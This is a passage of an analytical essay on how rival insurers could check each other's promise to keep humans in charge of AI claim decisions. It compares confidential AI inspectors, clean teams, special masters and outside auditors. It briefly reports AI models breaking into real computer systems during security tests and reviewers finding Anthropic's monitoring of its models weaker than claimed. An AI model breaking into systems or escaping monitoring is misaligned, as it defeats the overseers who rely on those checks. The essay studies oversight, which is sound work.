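The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The exception was Gemma, whose accuracy on the set task fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On unrelated tests of general knowledge and common sense, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

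An inspector that gives only a verdict needs few of these defences, because a simple filter can block everything except the three permitted answers. They matter more for the fuller report that Forethought proposed. The leakage figures are less reassuring for that report, because Duddu and He identified secrets with an automatic tool that searched only for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. They acknowledge that the true leakage may be higher, since nobody counted the secrets the tool missed. The score above which A suspects fraud, for example, fits none of those categories. A could add it to the list, but A would have to think of every such secret beforehand.

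Attestation added at most 0.18% to the running time, plus about a minute at the start to hash the model. The monitor is slower. A model needed two or three seconds to answer a question about a document, the monitor took another 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and a rewrite took 29 seconds more.

The most resource-intensive protection hides which records the model consults. The machine's operator cannot read encrypted files but can see which ones the software fetches. If A hosted the machine, it might learn which manager the inspector was investigating. Duddu and He's system therefore reads the entire database in a fixed order for every batch of questions, taking notes as it goes. An observer who tried to guess which record mattered was right 5% of the time, compared with 63% when the system fetched only the records it needed.

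This takes about two or three seconds per record, and Duddu and He consider it prohibitive beyond 100,000 records. A has a million. One machine would need between 22 and 37 days to read them once, although 100 machines could do it in under nine hours. The bigger difficulty is that a good inspector follows leads. In the imagined inspection of A, it found a manager's hasty approvals and then searched for her notes. If the reading order were fixed, each new round of questions would require reading all million records again.

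Duddu and He assume strong attackers who know the defences and may control all the software outside the protected area. But they leave out side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, and they assume that the chip makers are honest. More importantly for B, their tests measure only whether an attacker can get secrets out, whereas an inspected party that has broken the agreement wants to keep the inspector from finding the truth.

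### What a valid attestation leaves open

Suppose A leaves 5,000 chat messages out of the upload, including the one in which the director told a manager to stop reversing the AI's denials. The inspector reads the other 995,000 records and reports "compliant". The verdict is wrong, but it passes all of B's checks because the signature is genuine, the code matches the agreed list and the hash matches the files the inspector read.

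Bicakci designed a defence against missing material for AI-assisted grant evaluation, where an agency might remove part of a proposal before the model reads it. The signed record includes a hash of the original submission, so an applicant who kept the proposal can show that it doesn't match the hash. But no one outside A has a copy of A's chat messages to compare. The payment ledger can reveal missing approval logs, but no similar record lists the conversations managers should have had.

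The chip would also sign a verdict based on poor judgement, for example if the inspector had all the files but dismissed the manager's 350 straight approvals as a run of weak claims. As Bicakci writes, remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". B could ask for another inspection, but the same model reading the same files might well make the same mistake, and the signature would again be valid.

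## The case for human intermediaries such as clean teams and special masters

Supporters of human intermediaries want a person to be accountable for the verdict. If a reviewer wrongly clears A, B can question her under oath and sue her, and if she is a lawyer she may lose her licence. A chip or a model can't be held accountable in these ways. Rivals also have decades of experience in passing secrets through such people in mergers and in court. Supporters would let AI sort the records but have a person judge them.

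### Clean teams

Companies that plan to merge need to know a good deal about each other. Until the deal closes they are still competitors, though, and antitrust law limits what they may share. A clean team lets them study sensitive figures without showing them to anyone who sets prices. It usually works like this:

1. Lawyers for both companies list the information that ordinary deal staff may not see, such as current prices, customer terms and product plans.
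2. They choose the members, mostly outside lawyers and consultants. Employees may join only if they have no part in pricing, sales or purchasing.
3. Each member signs an agreement to use the information only for the stated purpose, keep the raw data inside the team and return or destroy it afterwards.
4. The team studies the data in a separate data room and turns it into totals, averages or ranges.
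5. A lawyer reads each report before it leaves the team and removes anything that would let a reader work out a particular price or customer.
6. If the deal collapses, employees who served on the team stay out of pricing and sales jobs for an agreed period.

Averages protect little when there are only two companies, because insurer B can work out A's figures from the average and its own. A clean team for A and B would avoid this by reporting only a verdict. The lawyer in step 5 would then also have little to do.

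Companies that skip these steps can face large fines. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, a competitor of two companies Altice already owned. The Commission found that Altice had sought and received detailed, commercially sensitive information before it had approval for the deal, outside any confidentiality agreement. The fine also covered Altice's intervention in PT Portugal's business decisions. The EU's courts later reduced the fine slightly but upheld most of the decision.

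The Altice case is evidence of what can happen without a clean team, but it is little evidence of how well clean teams keep secrets. An authority can find an email that went to the wrong person much more easily than it can find a former team member using what he remembers.

Mergers are also easier in one respect, because the companies expect to combine, whereas A and B would remain rivals and repeat the exercise every quarter. An employee of B who read A's files could hardly go back to work at B, so the team would have to consist of outsiders.

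### Special masters

When two sides in a lawsuit cannot agree on who should look at disputed documents, a judge can appoint a special master. Rule 53 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the process. The judge first hears both sides, who may suggest candidates, and the candidate discloses any conflicts of interest. The judge's order states the master's duties and pay, and when the master may speak to one side alone. A master can hold hearings, compel evidence and impose some penalties. Either side can object to the master's findings, and the judge normally decides those objections afresh.

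Even bitter opponents can agree on a person to review confidential records. After the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida home in 2022, his lawyers asked for a special master to pick out any privileged documents. Each side proposed two candidates, and the Justice Department accepted one of Trump's, senior judge Raymond Dearie. He was to review about 11,000 documents, with Trump paying the whole cost. Dearie took no extra pay, but the retired magistrate judge who assisted him charged $500 an hour.

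Dearie never finished his review, because that December an appeals court ruled that the judge who appointed him had lacked the authority to order it. A special master's power comes from a court, and A and B are not in court. They could create a similar role by contract, with an arbitrator to enforce it. No court has authority over Washington and Beijing, so a neutral reviewer between them could work only as long as both governments allowed it.

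### Secure rooms and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts have also found ways to let a rival's experts study a company's secrets without taking them away. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for patent cases. Under this order, the owner of source code (the human-readable text of a program) puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room. The other side's experts can search the code but not copy it, though they may request a limited number of printed pages. Anyone who has read the most sensitive technical material may not help write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

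Authors who sued OpenAI for copyright infringement examined its training data under similar rules, at the company's offices. The New York Times, which has its own suit, searched the data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching before OpenAI engineers erased much of their work from one of the machines. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. On either account, OpenAI controlled the machines used to inspect its data.

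The next dispute was over users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had kept tens of billions of them, and the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI resisted handing over the whole sample, citing its users' privacy. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over all 20 million with users' identities removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word copies of articles in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

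The publishers doubt they have seen everything. They have asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. This is one side's accusation, but it concerns a weakness that a sealed environment shares. Reviewers can read only what the inspected party has kept and handed over.

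As of November, Stein had still not ruled on the main question, whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that both sides had asked him in September to decide it without a trial, and that he had since admitted 56 briefs from outsiders.

A court can make a reluctant company open its files, which no private inspector can do. In October, another judge gave Apple some of the OpenAI documents and employee testimony it wanted for a trade-secret suit (AppleInsider, *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules*, 2026). But courts must also be somewhat open to the public. In September, internal messages from the publishers' case became public, including one in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" (Abu-Fadel, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright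 case*, 2026). A would not want its fraud rules to become public that way, so it would probably insist on private arbitration.

### How outsiders review AI companies

A newer practice is closer to what A and B need, because reviewers read a company's secrets and tell outsiders what they concluded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this routine for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as training processes, governance records and the inner workings of models. They would see more if the audit was meant to give more confidence. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI might summarise it for the auditors.

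Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

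B would need something near the fourth level, since A has a motive to deceive it. The standard that makes an AI inspector difficult is therefore out of reach for human auditors too, at least in the judgement of people who want more auditing. (Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, a non-profit that carries out such reviews.)

Four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already let one outside team, METR, see non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies had volunteered, however, and METR was not checking a promise they had made to each other.

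METR's later work with Anthropic shows more clearly what private access adds. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, using the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

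Examples withheld from the public version did lead METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report alone would have agreed with METR on the level of risk but trusted the safeguards too much. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

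For a second assessment, published in November, METR saw much more than the report. It again agreed that the risk was low, this time from AI automating AI research. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

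Anthropic's competitors are therefore in much the same position as B would be. They have a conclusion they cannot check, from someone who saw the evidence. But they also know METR's record, its staff and the outline of its reasoning, which is more than a three-value verdict would give them.

Human reviewers still have to convince both sides that they are neutral. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risks. The company under audit also often pays the auditor, which raises further doubts. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for anyone who moves between auditing and industry, in either direction.

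### Inspectors who stay

An auditor who visits once sees what the company has prepared, whereas a resident inspector works on the site every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They can go almost anywhere an employee can, and the plant is not allowed to warn its staff that one is coming. The Commission moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

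Some members of Congress want something similar for AI. In November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which one of them said would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check AI companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A December draft of the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two competing bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Under the July version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee these organisations (summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

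The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which is close to what A and B promised each other. An evaluator would have to find out whether the oversight was real. Testing a model would not show this, but someone who worked in the building might notice that nobody ever questioned the model's recommendations.

The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Outside review may begin sooner by other means. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

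At insurer A, a resident could sit in on claims meetings and ask the manager who approved 350 denials in a row why he never disagreed. She might learn more that way than from any log. She would also come to know A's business about as well as its managers do.

### Reading insurer A's million records

At a minute a record, the 16,700 hours of reading would occupy 32 full-time reviewers for the whole quarter. The reviewers would cost about $1 million at an assumed $60 an hour for contract lawyers, or more than $8 million at the $500 an hour that Dearie's assistant charged. Two large insurers could afford the lower figure, which comes to $100 for each denial above $10,000.

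The bigger problem is that each reviewer would see only about 31,000 of the records. If a coordinator assigned them at random, the message in which a director told a manager to stop reversing the AI's decisions would go to someone who had seen only a few of that manager's approvals. Giving each reviewer a whole department's records would help, but instructions can come from outside the department.

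Software could narrow the search, as it already does in large lawsuits. If it picked out one record in a hundred, a single reviewer could read those 10,000 records in 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. However, the reviewer would not see any relevant records that the software had missed.

In a search of Anthropic's own records, people and machines each made up for the other's limits. The company used an AI search to look for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts with simpler software and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million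 that were flagged. At a minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to read even the flagged transcripts.

### Whether a sample would be enough

Supporters of human review can reply that nobody needs to read everything. Financial auditors work from samples, and so do the parties in the OpenAI case. Suppose a neutral reviewer picks 300 of A's 10,000 denials at random and reads every record connected to them. If A's million records were spread evenly across the denials, the reviewer would read 30,000 records, which is 500 hours of work for one person each quarter.

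If 1% of the denials had only nominal approval, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). If only ten denials in the whole quarter had nominal approval, the chance would be about 26%. An insurer would have to cheat on a large scale to save much money, and the sample would be most likely to catch large-scale cheating.

This assumes that a reviewer would recognise a nominal approval on reading the file. At A, the evidence was a run of 350 approvals, each of which looked normal on its own. A better plan would be to sample managers. Suppose A has 30 managers and the reviewers read everything from three chosen at random, which would take about 1,700 hours. If half the managers were approving whatever the AI recommended, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only one manager was doing so, the chance would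 be 10%.

In the simple game at the start, a check had to catch cheating more than a third of the time to make honesty the better choice. Checking a sample of managers easily meets that threshold when cheating is widespread. It falls short when only one manager cheats, although A would also gain much less from that. No sample can support the verdict "compliant" if a single violation breaks the contract. In the OpenAI case, there were 24 copied passages in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, so a 1% sample would probably have contained none.

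### What reviewers remember

Sampling reduces the number of people who learn A's secrets, but those people still remember the secrets. A US appeals court observed in *FTC v. Exxon*, a 1980 merger case, that people find it very hard to set aside what they have learned, however good their intentions.

The problem gets worse with time. If A's 32 reviewers stayed three years on average and others replaced them as they left, about 85 people would have read its files by the end of the fifth year. The reviewers who know insurance well enough to spot a nominal approval are also the ones B or another competitor would most like to hire.

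The usual answer is to restrict reviewers' later jobs, which works best for secrets that go out of date. If A changes its fraud score every year, a reviewer who waits 18 months before joining B brings nothing of use. But A's general approach to settling claims may stay the same for a decade, and few skilled people would accept a ban that long. They could also ignore the ban in places such as California, which refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A and B could instead choose retired judges and others near the end of their careers, but few of them also understand claims software.

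The threat of punishment helps only if someone discovers the leak. During a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers received the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia, which Samsung was not allowed to see. In 2012 the law firm sent Samsung a report without blacking out all of those terms, and dozens of employees could read them. A judge later ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in legal costs. But Nokia said it learned of the leak only because a Samsung executive mentioned the terms during a negotiation. If a former reviewer joined B and quietly suggested a better fraud score, A would have no such clue.

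## The case that AI inspection is itself a delegation of authority

Insurers A and B agree to keep people in charge of important decisions, and then ask software to decide whether either of them has broken the agreement. Critics say this defeats the agreement's purpose. A verdict of "not compliant" could cost A millions of dollars or end the agreement, yet B could not check the verdict, and A would not know which of its million records had counted against it.

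The agreement's own standard supports the critics. Suppose B's chief executive receives only the words "not compliant" and imposes the agreed penalty. Her approval is then nominal, and the inspector has made the decision.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI could betray them and they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the AI's choice prevails in practice, even if a human could still refuse. The essay compares this to a child king whose word is law but who follows his grand vizier's advice, so anyone wondering whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. One reader commented that a president who made all his own decisions, but from an AI's briefings, would be doing much the same thing. B's chief executive is in that position, because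 she is free to ignore the verdict but knows nothing else about A's conduct.

### Searching, judging and punishing

How far this objection reaches depends on the inspector's job. It could search the records, judge what happened, or decide what follows.

The objection is weakest when the AI only searches for files and a person reads them, because that person sees the evidence directly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested such a tool on court cases in which one side had not responded. The tool raised reviewers' average accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%.

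Searching still gives an AI inspector some power, because people may never read what it leaves out. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban uses software to list possible earthquakes and explosions, and analysts review the list. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the software had missed about 20% of the events in the analysts' reviewed bulletin. The analysts could add those events because they had the underlying recordings. A reviewer who saw only the files an AI inspector had flagged could not find the ones it had missed.

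Letting an AI judge the facts transfers more authority to it, and arbitration has begun to try this. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes a service for construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. If both sides agree to use it, an AI weighs the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The Association reports savings of at least 35%, but not how often arbitrators change the draft, which would be the best clue to whether their approval is more than nominal. The arbitrators can at least read the whole file, which nobody at B could do. The Association also considers the service unsuitable, for now, for complex or subjective cases, which surely include deciding whether a manager had real power to overrule an AI.

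The objection is strongest when the inspector's verdict also determines the consequences, as when a contract makes the penalty automatic, because no person then acts between the verdict and the punishment. Two insurers could survive a mistaken fine, but a government wrongly told that its rival was "not compliant" might drop its own limits on AI. The rival's leaders, knowing they had kept their word, would see this as bad faith.

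The test-ban treaty, which has not yet entered into force, keeps the three jobs apart. Pearce, in *North Korea*, describes how this worked after the North Korean nuclear test of October 2006. Within two hours, software had located the event to an area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres. Analysts confirmed the event and narrowed the area to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the maximum the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. Under the treaty, member states make the final judgement about what happened. But this division of labour depends on every member being able to have its own seismologists examine the data, and A and B rule out that openness.

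### Whether people notice when the machine is wrong

Having a person decide what the facts are achieves little if that person believes whatever the AI inspector reports. Much of the evidence on this kind of deference comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews that evidence.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's health was at stake, so the experiment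 shows that experts can be misled but not how often they would be in practice.

An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when the readers worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's help. The study is small, but it suggests that reviewers may be less likely to find a violation in a file if they know the AI inspector has cleared it.

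Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given faulty AI suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same bad advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so a special master's mistake might be accepted as readily as an AI inspector's.

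Reputation also affects how much reviewers check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which were defective. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. Those told it was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews.

People overrule machines that are often wrong. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-ban analysts rejected more than 58% of the events in one set of automatic listings. One of their main clues was that a nearby station had recorded nothing when a real event should have shaken it. An inspector good enough for A and B to adopt would make far fewer mistakes, so its reviewers would have less reason to look hard for them.

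In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. They therefore create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. On this view, having a human sign the inspector's verdict could do harm if it persuaded A and B to rely on an inspector they would otherwise have doubted.

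### How auditors could lose the ability to object

Relying on an AI inspector could also weaken human oversight gradually. If an AI inspected both insurers every quarter for ten years, the insurers would have little reason to keep paying human auditors. The auditors who stayed would get less practice, and few newcomers would learn the work. An auditor who disagreed with the inspector would have far less of a track record than the AI. People might still have the right to overrule it but lack the skill and standing to do so.

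Two colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether doctors lose skill after they start using AI. In the first, from 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients' colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Sánchez points out that a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the drop.

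Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and found no significant loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. But the AI had not improved these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The margin of error also allows for a fall to about 23%.

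The doctors in both studies kept performing colonoscopies. Auditors replaced by an AI would stop reading files altogether, so they could lose more skill than these doctors did. But spotting a polyp on a screen is a different skill from working out who made a decision.

Accountancy may soon provide closer evidence. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reported on KPMG's first AI-based audit of a company listed in Britain. KPMG said the AI had examined some issues more deeply than its own accountants, though people still had to intervene. If such results lead firms to hire fewer junior accountants, they will later have fewer senior ones who can tell when the AI is wrong. Firms may be slow to notice this, since Britain's audit regulator found that the six largest were using AI tools without formally measuring the effect on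 audit quality, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). Under the regulator's later guidance, firms remain as accountable as before for the quality of their audits, as ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* (2026) explains, so they could be accountable for work that their staff are unable to judge.

Inspections can also continue after they have stopped revealing anything. Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999) examines the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Power argues that the demands on audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities", and that organisations increasingly arrange their work so that auditors can check it. A and B could exchange "compliant" verdicts for years without anyone asking whether the inspector would have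 noticed a violation. But Power was writing about human auditors, so his argument is no reason to prefer them to an AI.

### Leaving people the questions, a sample and the penalty

Supporters reply that people can keep the parts of the job that carry authority. People would write the inspector's questions, re-examine a random sample of its work and decide any penalty.

People who write the inspector's questions control the standard but have less control over how the inspector applies it. If they ask whether the manager had real power to overrule the AI, the inspector has to use a great deal of judgment. Asking whether the manager spent five minutes on the file would require almost no judgment, but A could meet that test without keeping its promise.

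B's chief executive also has only partial control over the penalty. She can choose how severe to be, but she cannot tell from a one-word verdict whether A is guilty. She would have more real authority if "not compliant" led only to an inquiry, in which someone both insurers accept would read the evidence. That person would learn some of A's secrets, though far fewer than a full team of auditors would.

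The check on the AI inspector therefore depends mainly on the random sample, which has to include files the inspector cleared. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food-aid payments. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions meeting an accuracy target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only the AI's flags, but only from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews of other cases. With those ordinary reviews in place, a similar fall in people's success at correcting flagged errors reduced the number from 27 to 24. The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but it makes sense that a human sample would reduce dependence on the AI and increase dependence on the human reviewers.

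*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts catch an AI's errors, though on a different task. It planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors overall and 55% of the largest, and they objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Suppose people reviewing A performed equally well. If the inspector had wrongly cleared 100 of the 10,000 denials, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The reviewers would have a 73% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% if they never missed an error. But they would also object to about 30 correct findings, so only about one objection in 24 would be right. A and B would need a second reading to determine which objections were right, and might be tempted to side with the inspector every time.

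The sample reviewers could easily slip into nominal approval too. The best protection is probably to have them judge each file before they see the inspector's finding, so that they can't simply approve it. Sánchez similarly recommends that doctors form their own view before consulting an AI. Judging files first would also keep reviewers in practice, but it would not make them good at the job, and even qualified people miss errors that are easy to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which was later overturned on appeal.

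### Whether the alternative is no verification at all

Another reply is that rivals who reject an AI inspector may end up with no inspector. *Types of Handoff to AIs* says one reason to trust AIs is to enforce agreements, since people may break their word and a suitably trained AI might not. It also predicts that powerful people will hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits.

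This reply makes the insurers' choice sound starker than it is, since human reviewers could still catch widespread cheating by checking a sample of records. The reply is stronger for governments, which would hardly let a rival's auditors read their nuclear files.

Even then, a bad check can be worse than none. If A cheated while a faulty inspector kept reporting "compliant", B would go on paying people to make its decisions. B would then score 0 in the simple game described earlier, less than if both had delegated.

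Supporters can also argue that the insurers are handing over very little. Their managers make 20,000 covered decisions a quarter between them, whereas the inspector issues two verdicts and never refuses a sick customer's claim. This argument is good as long as the penalties are modest, but it is weaker between governments, where one verdict could matter more than most of the decisions it protects. The inspector could also come to influence all 20,000 decisions, because managers would learn what it accepts as a genuine human decision and work to that standard. A and B would have to review that standard regularly and change it when they disagreed with it.

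### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would secretly plant errors in the inspector's findings, clearing some managers who had broken the rules and accusing some who had not, and count how many of the errors human reviewers caught. They would run the test repeatedly over several years with two groups of reviewers, one that worked with the inspector every day and one that kept reading files unaided. If only the first group got worse, the fear of lost skill would be justified, and A and B would have to pay for regular practice. If neither group ever caught many errors, human approval would be nominal from the start, and the case for limiting the inspector to searching would be much stronger.

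The planted errors would have to be subtle and rare. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are, and cites research showing that people miss more of what they seldom see. But rare errors require a very large study. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 44% to 34%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 370 planted errors in each year compared. Reviewing 300 of A's denials each quarter makes 1,200 a year, so nearly a third would have to contain a planted error, and the reviewers would soon expect them. If only 1% of reviews contained one, the study would need 37,000 reviews a year, which would take about 31 insurers the size of A.

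## What internal records can show about who made a decision

A typical claim file at insurer A will show that an AI recommended refusing the claim and that a manager signed the refusal. Whether she had real power to overrule the AI depends on what would have happened if she had disagreed, and in most files she did not disagree.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who hasn't studied the options may do best to accept a subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, and the subordinate then decides in practice.

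In their model, the boss learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. An AI that reads every file has an *e* close to 1. If A's manager properly studies one file in ten, the AI has real authority over about 90% of her decisions, although she has the right to overrule it on every one.

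Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded boss, urgent decisions and the way the organisation measures performance. All of these can occur in a claims department. They also list reputation, so an AI may gain control by being good at its job.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that an AI can also gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the final sign-off. Suppose A's AI offers a manager two choices: refuse the claim, or refuse it and invite the customer to send more evidence. She thinks hard and picks the second. Her notes would look like genuine deliberation, but the AI had already ruled out paying. An inspector could discover this only if A kept a record of the options she saw as well as the one she chose.

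Some of the control may lie outside A. Companies that sell AI models train them to favour certain values, and Park found that this training made one open model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances warranted it. A's managers could still reject the advice, but they might not be able to get different advice. The reasons would be in the vendor's files.

### What the law counts as a human decision

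Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish human decisions from automated ones. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces.

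The EU's highest court made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. The agency argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in her legal protection, because the agency would not count as having decided and the lender could not explain how the score came about.

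As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, this conclusion depends on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The evidence was therefore a pattern across many decisions, which no single loan file could have shown. The judgment did not depend on whether a bank employee had thought about the application.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it said that staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic. For instance, Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. In a parallel case, the court also found that Ola, another ride-hailing company, had made automated decisions about its drivers.

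The Uber ruling put the burden of proof on the company that held the records. A and B could do the same by treating a denial as the AI's decision unless the file shows that a person made it. This would produce fewer "could not determine" verdicts, but it would also wrongly fault honest managers who keep poor notes.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that they must weigh it up rather than apply it routinely. If they routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The Dutch regulator took a similar position in draft guidance published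 in 2025, and warned that time pressure, lack of knowledge and unclear on-screen information can make human involvement less meaningful.

These tests could give different answers about the same insurer. If A's managers follow the AI's advice in almost every case, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the AI is deciding, however carefully the managers read the advice. Under the British guidance, A could show that they had read it carefully and agreed with it. A and B need to choose between these tests before they ask an inspector anything.

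### Cigna and UnitedHealth

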